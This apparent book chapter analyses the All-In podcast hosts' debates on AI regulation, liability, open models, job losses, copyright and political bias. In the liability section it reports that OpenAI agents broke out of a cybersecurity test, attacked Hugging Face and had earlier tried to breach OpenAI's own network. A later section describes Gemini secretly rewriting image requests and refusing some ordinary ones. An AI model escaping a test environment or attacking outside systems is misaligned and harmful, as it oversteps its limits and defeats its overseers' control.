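### Claude Fable 5 and the fertilizer comparison

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In April it had restricted a model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of the model's skill at hacking. Debating Fable 5 on *All-In* in June, Calacanis took two positions that are hard to reconcile.

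Calacanis made his own prediction that regulation would be used against open models, in line with his earlier complaints about companies that wanted to be among the last winners. But he also made the strongest case of the four for Amodei's caution, by comparing access to a powerful model with the sale of fertilizer. Governments control fertilizer that can be made into explosives because prosecuting a bomber after the explosion is too late. He was presenting Amodei's side of the debate, so the comparison shows that he understood the argument but is weaker evidence of what he would vote for.

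The principle is good, but American practice is looser than the comparison suggests. A truck bomb made largely from ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. Congress ordered controls on its sale in 2007, and the Department of Homeland Security proposed rules in 2011 but never completed them. The European Union restricts sales of the concentrated form to the public. Governments can accept the case for prevention and still take decades to act, and such delays matter for AI because it changes every few months.

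The fertilizer comparison also undercuts Calacanis's defence of open models. A shop can refuse to sell a tonne of fertilizer to a suspicious customer, and a customer who buys one bag can't copy it. Anthropic can similarly refuse customers, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't control who uses them. Anyone who accepts the comparison for the most dangerous models therefore has a reason to stop developers from publishing their weights, which is the use of regulation that Calacanis warned about. He could argue that open models are not yet dangerous enough to count as explosives, but somebody would have to test whether that was true of each model before its release.

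His co-hosts each proposed putting the controls in a different place. Palihapitiya proposed identity checks like those banks run on new customers. These would deter some criminals and help the police trace others, but would leave users with somewhat less privacy. They also only work where a company controls access, because one verified customer could download an open model and pass it to anybody.

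Friedberg preferred to regulate harmful outputs rather than models, consistent with his opposition in 2024 to government inspection of code and weights. If "outputs" means the text a model produces, someone has to filter it, and a user running an open model at home can remove the filter. If it means harm done in the world, the proposal is close to ordinary criminal law, and the fertilizer comparison was an argument that such law acts too late.

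Sacks pointed to the companies that make DNA to order, which can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. This was the best of the replies because it would work whether the customer had used an open or a closed model. But every supplier would have to take part, and screening would not prevent cyberattacks, which require no laboratory or supplier. Because screening is also a control imposed before any harm occurs, Sacks had in effect accepted Calacanis's principle but applied it to DNA suppliers instead of AI models. He still suspected that Anthropic's caution was a bid for regulatory capture, but even if he was right, the danger from made-to-order DNA would remain.

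The fertilizer argument seems to conflict with Calacanis's remark about precogs, but the two can be reconciled. A government can wait to see how many people lose their jobs and then compensate them, but it can't compensate the dead. On that view, early action makes sense for irreversible harms and is premature for the rest. This is a sensible rule, and it would make existential risk the top priority.

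### Can liability replace rules?

Sacks, who told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", soon proposed a general alternative to an approval regime. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability to discipline AI companies. Under this approach, a company may release what it likes but must pay for any damage, so the prospect of lawsuits makes it careful. Startups avoid the cost of a licence, and officials do not have to predict what a model will do. The European Union has already adopted a strict version, which applies from 9 December and does not require victims to prove that the company was negligent.

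Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had appeared at the 2023 Senate hearing with Altman, agreed that companies should pay for the harm they cause. But in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), he objected to treating liability as an argument against regulation. He cited the investor Mark Cuban's reply to Sacks that somebody would still have to pass new laws for AI or work out how the existing ones apply to it. Car makers face both safety standards and lawsuits, and the standards help a court decide whether a car was defective.

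Calacanis's comparison shows another weakness of liability. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against a disaster large enough to bankrupt it. Victims also need evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had allowed the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, only six days in its offices and limited them to the attack itself, excluding the agents' earlier efforts to break through OpenAI's own network. The investigators also had no access to the internal model largely responsible for starting the attack, and about 10 percent of the logs of the agents' activity no longer existed. A court could order OpenAI to give investigators more time in its offices, but it could not recover the missing logs. A rule requiring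 companies to keep such records would make Sacks's own remedy work better.

The suspicion of regulatory capture was better founded that September than in 2023. Senator Josh Hawley, whom Marcus quotes, attacked AI executives for warning of catastrophe while asking for an exemption from antitrust law. Such an exemption could let competitors agree to slow down, but it could also protect a cartel. Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, but a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful one.

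### Open models and the price of tokens

Besides his concern about regulatory capture, Calacanis cared about open models because they affect what his startups pay for AI. Meta had made its Llama models free to download, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open model that could compete with OpenAI's best reasoning models of the time. Within a week, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a single day, as investors began to doubt that the most expensive models would stay far enough ahead to justify their cost.

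By July 2026 Calacanis was applying that doubt to the labs. StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg* credits him with arguing that competition from open models could keep Anthropic and OpenAI from reaching the IPO valuations they hoped for. Those valuations depend on profits many years away. If a company can download a model nearly as good as Claude, Anthropic has to cut its prices or lose the business, and either would reduce those profits.

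The same debate contained the best objection to this forecast. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI built its open model Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's models, or training Kimi on their answers. If he was right, some cheap open models depend on the expensive labs continuing to do the original work. Open models could then hold down the price of last year's abilities while the labs kept charging high prices for the newest ones. Startups that need only last year's abilities would benefit greatly, and these probably include many that Calacanis backs.

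He applied the same logic in June 2026 when he warned founders not to trade equity for OpenAI tokens. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. A startup that accepts such a deal permanently gives up equity for something that tends to get cheaper. If the startup succeeds, a few percent of its shares could be worth millions, long after the tokens have been used up. It also has less reason to switch to an open model while it still has credit with OpenAI.

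The advice is sound, but Calacanis has a financial interest in it. LAUNCH buys shares in young companies, so an AI lab that offers them tokens for shares is competing with him. His cash is more useful to founders because they can spend it on any company's tokens, a server for an open model or rent.

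## Jobs, copyright and political bias: who gains and who pays

Calacanis welcomes smaller teams in his startups, but these also mean fewer jobs. Since early 2025 he has argued about this on air with Sacks, who thinks the fear of job losses is exaggerated.

### How many jobs, and how soon

In February 2025 the *All-In* hosts discussed Vance's Paris speech with the investor Naval Ravikant. According to Speak's transcript, Calacanis took it for granted that drivers and cashiers would lose their jobs to machines. Sacks replied that nobody knew whether AI would cost millions of jobs, and that so far it was a better search engine that helped teenagers cheat on essays. Ravikant added that many of the driving jobs now at risk had not existed until Uber and DoorDash created them. At the time, Calacanis put himself in the camp of "more opportunity", and he gave the example of cheaper special effects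 leading to more *Star Wars* series.

By September his forecasts had become much starker. He told the Bulwark Podcast that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers before 2030, and that UPS and FedEx jobs would go too. IBTimes UK's *'Every Amazon Worker, UPS, Gone, FedEx, Gone'* put the total at about 2.5 million jobs. In a post on X that month, quoted by Rude Vulture, he was more cautious, saying that hard labour would disappear "over the next decade" and that the transition would still be under way in 2030. He welcomed the change, according to Benzinga's *Jason Calacanis Says Amazon Will Replace All Factory Workers And Drivers* (2025), and also expected AI to double office workers' productivity while companies employed fewer of them.

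He brought up Amazon again in the "bailout" episode of 7 November 2025. According to Shortform, he cited its warehouse automation and a leaked company document, and blamed AI for a jump in unemployment among people aged 20 to 24. He said companies would rather train an AI system than a beginner, and that he had seen startups make that choice. Sacks answered with figures showing that white-collar work had kept a steady share of employment. Two days later Calacanis published an essay, "The Terror of the Great AI Displacement", in his newsletter.

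The two men were partly discussing different jobs. Sacks's white-collar employment figures didn't measure warehouse work, and warehouse robots are little evidence of whether a language model can replace a junior analyst. His figures also covered office workers of every age, so they could have stayed steady while companies stopped hiring graduates.

The leaked plans were less drastic than Calacanis's forecast. The New York Times had reported in October that Amazon hoped to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people by 2033 while selling twice as many products. Amazon said the documents gave an incomplete picture. Del Rey (2025) recalls in *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* that a year earlier Tye Brady, Amazon's chief robotics technologist, had dismissed talk of robots against humans in its warehouses as a "myth". Warehouse workers leave often, so Amazon could carry out the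 plan without layoffs by not replacing those who leave. The jobs would still disappear, but more slowly than Calacanis predicted.

### The debate with Gurley

The venture capitalist Bill Gurley, an early backer of Uber, joined the show on 29 May 2026, soon after Pope Leo XIV had published an encyclical on AI. Gurley responded that since 1891, when an earlier pope wrote about the harms of industry, the working week had fallen from more than 60 hours to 34 and real wages had risen at least eightfold, according to Shortform's *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026). This is good evidence that technology makes societies richer in the long run, but gains spread over 135 years may come too late to help a 50-year-old truck driver.

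Calacanis pointed out that executives such as Zuckerberg had named AI as a reason for layoffs. Palihapitiya and Sacks thought that technology companies had hired too many people after the pandemic and were using AI as an excuse, which Sacks called "AI washing". The Miami Herald reported that technology companies had announced more than 115,000 layoffs by the end of May, and that Meta, Amazon and Snap had all cited AI. The executives' statements are weak evidence for either side, since a chief executive would rather tell investors that AI has made the company efficient than admit to hiring badly.

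Sacks had better evidence in the national figures. Unemployment was 4.3 percent, and job postings for software engineers had risen 15 percent in a year, even though writing code was what AI did best. In June he added that the economy had gained 172,000 jobs in May.

Calacanis observed that Americans leave or lose 25 to 35 million jobs a year, far more than automation was likely to destroy. The comparison is misleading because when a driver quits and the company hires another, the job still exists, whereas a self-driving truck removes it. Calacanis still expected most taxi and truck drivers to lose their work, along with hundreds of thousands of warehouse workers. He advised people laid off by technology companies to start small companies using AI. LAUNCH finds its investments among such companies.

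### What the figures showed by late 2026

Unemployment had fallen to 4.0 percent in November 2026, but employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls than in October, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026). Sacks was therefore right that AI had not caused mass unemployment, though the job growth he had cited in June had stopped.

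The unemployment rate can't show whether Calacanis's predictions are right, because they mostly concern particular occupations. The 2.5 million jobs at Amazon, UPS and FedEx are less than 2 percent of American employment. If they disappeared over several years, many of the workers would find other jobs, often worse ones, and the national unemployment rate might hardly change.

Calacanis's point about beginners has held up better. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The gap doesn't prove that AI was the cause, but it is where his explanation predicts. The lack of widespread displacement gives Sacks some support. Together with the stalled payrolls, the finding looks more like a hiring freeze than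 the clearance of whole industries that Calacanis had forecast on the Bulwark Podcast. The title of his February 2026 newsletter, "The Great Hiring Hiatus", describes it better than that forecast did.

### A conference with one man and a bot

Calacanis is now trying such a freeze himself. On *This Week in Startups* on 30 November 2026, he said he was planning SHIP, a conference for software developers, almost entirely with Grok Bot, an agent made by Musk's company xAI. He would normally have hired three people, and he thought most organisers would need ten.

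*一人一AI，硅谷投资人想做成千万美元生意*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that Calacanis is aiming for 3,000 attendees and $10 million in revenue, half of it profit. He plans to sell 1,000 tickets at each of three prices: $100, $500 and about $2,000. Tickets would bring in about $2.6 million, and sponsors would have to supply the other $7.4 million. Grok Bot had designed several versions of the website, tested the application form and found three possible venues in Austin. When catering at one hotel came to about $1 million for two days, the bot suggested a cheaper hall with food trucks. Calacanis said each such task might once have taken an employee a week.

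None of this will appear in a count of layoffs, because three people were never hired and nobody lost a job. Calacanis has also given the bot the easier work so far. He wasn't sure whether he had connected the website to a database, which an employee would have checked. Almost three-quarters of the money has to come from sponsors, who will be paying largely for his name and audience. A conference organiser without a famous podcast couldn't expect the same result from the same software.

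The event has not taken place, and Calacanis had not yet set a date, city or venue. Grok Bot also sponsors his show. He said he learned about the advertisement only while recording and would have discussed the product anyway. Even so, his experiment is also a long demonstration of a sponsor's product, and he has two reasons to want it to succeed.

If SHIP works, Calacanis keeps what he would have paid in wages. Sacks described this problem on a national scale in February 2025, when he said that productivity gains had gone to capital instead of labour for thirty years. He blamed immigration and wanted less of it. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public a 50 percent stake in the AI companies. A displaced driver could then share in the profits without anyone having to prevent automation, but existing shareholders would bear the cost. If the plan applied to startups and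 worked by issuing new shares, a 7 percent stake like the one LAUNCH bought in Vishnu's company would shrink to 3.5 percent.

Calacanis dislikes this kind of politics. In November 2025 he accused Mamdani, who had campaigned in New York on rent freezes and higher taxes on the rich, of promising voters the impossible. But his own answer is that displaced workers should learn AI and start companies, which suits a laid-off engineer much better than a warehouse worker with no savings.

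### Should AI companies pay for what they train on?

Calacanis is far less relaxed when AI threatens the income of writers and broadcasters, a group that includes him. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train models without permission. OpenAI's defence is fair use, which American courts judge by four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. Calacanis relies mainly on the last, arguing that a newspaper or film studio should have the first chance to make money from new products based on its work.

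Calacanis gently put the question to Altman in May 2024 in *In conversation with Sam Altman*, and praised OpenAI for signing licences with publishers. Altman described a spectrum from a model learning the Pythagorean theorem from the web, which hardly anyone objects to, to a user asking for a song in the style of Taylor Swift. He thought the song request raised a problem even if the model had never trained on her songs, because it could have trained on text about her. He thought she should be able to opt in and get paid. He expected the argument to move from training to what models produce.

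One of the hosts objected that human musicians also learn by listening to other people's songs. Altman agreed, but said a request using an artist's name was different. This concession to artists was narrow, because it would give Swift some control over imitations but nothing to the thousands of musicians whom nobody asks for by name.

In February 2025, in the first big American ruling on AI and copyright, a judge decided that the startup Ross had infringed the copyright of Thomson Reuters. Ross had built a legal search engine using summaries copied from Westlaw, the Thomson Reuters database. Calacanis presented the ruling as a vindication and played an old clip of himself making the argument about markets. The ruling was a weaker precedent than he suggested, because Ross's product did not generate text and competed directly with Westlaw.

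He had cancelled his own Times subscription, which he kept mainly for Wirecutter, its product-review site, because ChatGPT now gave him recommendations based on Wirecutter's. One cancelled subscription proves little, but it is the kind of harm the fourth factor covers.

Calacanis predicted that the copyright dispute would end like the music industry's fight with Napster, with a licensed service like Spotify. He suggested that AI companies might pay content owners half or two-thirds of their revenue. But he put the chance of OpenAI losing badly to the Times at only 5 or 10 percent, and a company facing so small a risk has little reason to give up that much revenue. Prices at the time were far lower. Microsoft was offering him $2,500 to use his book for three years, and he planned to accept to set a precedent.

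His feelings about Altman had also influenced his position. Nine months after the friendly interview, he said he hoped OpenAI would lose the case and face an injunction because Altman had, he said, turned it into a closed company for his own benefit, which he called a "super weasel move". Calacanis made the argument for paying writers less persuasive by mixing it with his opinion of Altman, because the argument doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of him.

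### The co-hosts' replies

Palihapitiya told Calacanis in February that Calacanis had been right, but by July Palihapitiya had changed his mind. Trump had just said in Washington that AI companies could not make a deal for every article they used, and the hosts discussed his remark in the All-In Podcast episode *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap, Hot GDP Print*. Amazon had agreed to pay the Times at least $20 million a year for its content, but Palihapitiya thought such deals had peaked, and he was valuing copyrights as if they would soon be worth nothing.

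Calacanis offered to bet that the price would rise. He saw the Times's deal with Amazon as a legal move as well as a sale, because having a paying customer gave the Times a way to show how much money it had lost through OpenAI's use of its work. He calculated that $20 million would pay 100 journalists $200,000 each, and predicted that ten such deals would bring a golden age of journalism. That would require the owners to spend the money on journalists, and most publications are much less able than the Times to get such a deal.

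Friedberg made the best argument against Calacanis. He said that a novelist reads hundreds of books, learns from them and owes their authors nothing further, so developers whose models learn patterns from the open web should owe nothing either. He accepted that developers should pay for articles behind a paywall, and that it would be illegal for a model to reproduce a protected text. The analogy is weakest on scale, because a model can supply millions of readers at once, while even a well-read novelist writes one book at a time.

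Sacks worried mainly that Chinese companies would train on everything whether or not Americans paid. Calacanis called this "bullshit". He said American technology companies had spent decades asking their government to stop China from stealing their secrets, and could not now use China as an excuse to take other people's work. Calacanis had the stronger moral argument, but Sacks's practical point still holds, because American licence fees would be a cost that Chinese developers did not bear. Royalties would also be hard on developers of the open models that Calacanis defends, since a developer that gives its model away has no revenue to share.

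In C4SIF's *All-In Podcast Concerned But Confused about IP and AI Training*, Stephan Kinsella, a patent lawyer who wants to abolish copyright, accused all four hosts of confusing copyright, patents, trademarks and contracts. He said that Calacanis, who claimed to know the subject best, "mangles it too". One exchange supports this criticism. Palihapitiya asked what would happen if a model happened to produce something similar to a work it had not been trained on. Calacanis said the developer would have to take it down, but American copyright law does not forbid a work that someone created independently.

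Calacanis had also shown his co-hosts a picture of himself as a *Star Wars* villain. When Sacks asked whether it infringed Disney's rights, Calacanis replied that it was fair use. He may well have been right, but a few minutes later he insisted that anyone who used an artist's work needed the artist's permission. Kinsella's remedy, abolishing copyright, goes much further than the AI companies need. The Times could not object even if a chatbot reprinted its articles in full, which Friedberg and Sacks agreed should be illegal.

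American courts have since given each side part of what it wanted. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown enough harm to their market. He added that training without permission would often be illegal if authors could show such harm. Alsup's ruling supported Friedberg's view of learning, while Chhabria's reasoning supported Calacanis's view of markets, even though Meta won. The Supreme Court has not decided whether training is fair use.

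### Gemini's pictures and "woke AI"

In February 2024 users found that Google's Gemini would draw Black and Asian people as Nazi soldiers and seemed to refuse any request for a picture of white men. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* explains that Gemini rewrote users' requests to ask for more diverse people before passing them to the image generator, even when the result was historically absurd. Google paused the feature. It said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had also become too cautious.

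Google's co-founder Sergey Brin blamed poor testing, according to Fortune (2024), which put the fall in the market value of Google's parent company at $90 billion. Kahn (2024), in *What Google’s ‘woke’ AI image controversy says about AI*, reported that some critics wanted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to resign. Baker (2024), in *Google’s Gemini Tells Us Exactly What’s Wrong with Silicon Valley*, argued that Google had acted deliberately. Brin and Baker can both be right, because Google chose to add diversity to its pictures but failed to check how this would affect requests for subjects such as Vikings.

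In a chapter title for its 23 February episode, *All-In* asked whether Google was "too woke to function" (All-In Podcast, 2024). Judging by Shortform's (2024) summary, Calacanis was more interested in the product and Sacks in the politics. Calacanis complained that Gemini gave vague answers to political questions. Sacks worried about the beliefs of the people who had trained it, and feared that Google would correct the embarrassing pictures but leave subtler biases in place.

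The difference remained in July 2025, after Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Sacks called it his favourite of the three AI orders Trump signed that day. Calacanis was surprised and said people had mocked it, but decided Sacks had made a good case. He compared the order to denying a biased university public money while leaving it free to teach as it liked. Friedberg checked that the order covered only what the government bought, and Sacks confirmed that private companies could still sell biased models to anyone else.

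Calacanis also pointed out that a model needs to be neutral only by default, since an atheist or a Catholic could tell it to answer from their point of view. He said one of his startups had struggled with a learning app and then made a lot of money from a prayer app. So for an investor, a model with a point of view can be a good product. It is harder to settle who decides what counts as neutral when the customer is the government, and his university comparison doesn't solve that problem.

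In the May 2025 episode about "doomers", the hosts linked Gemini's Black George Washington to the network of AI-safety advocates and Biden officials they were attacking. The history doesn't support this link. OpenAI had announced a similar technique for its image generator in July 2022, more than a year before Biden's order on AI, and Google made its own decision about Gemini. Biden's order told agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms, but it contained no instruction for companies to change the race of people in pictures.

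The confusion probably comes from the word "safety". Technology companies use it both for rules about offensive or biased content and for preventing catastrophes, and OpenAI had presented its 2022 change as an improvement in safety. But people who fear that AI will help someone build a biological weapon gain nothing from an inaccurate picture of George Washington. Even Baker, who thought the pictures were deliberate, blamed Google.
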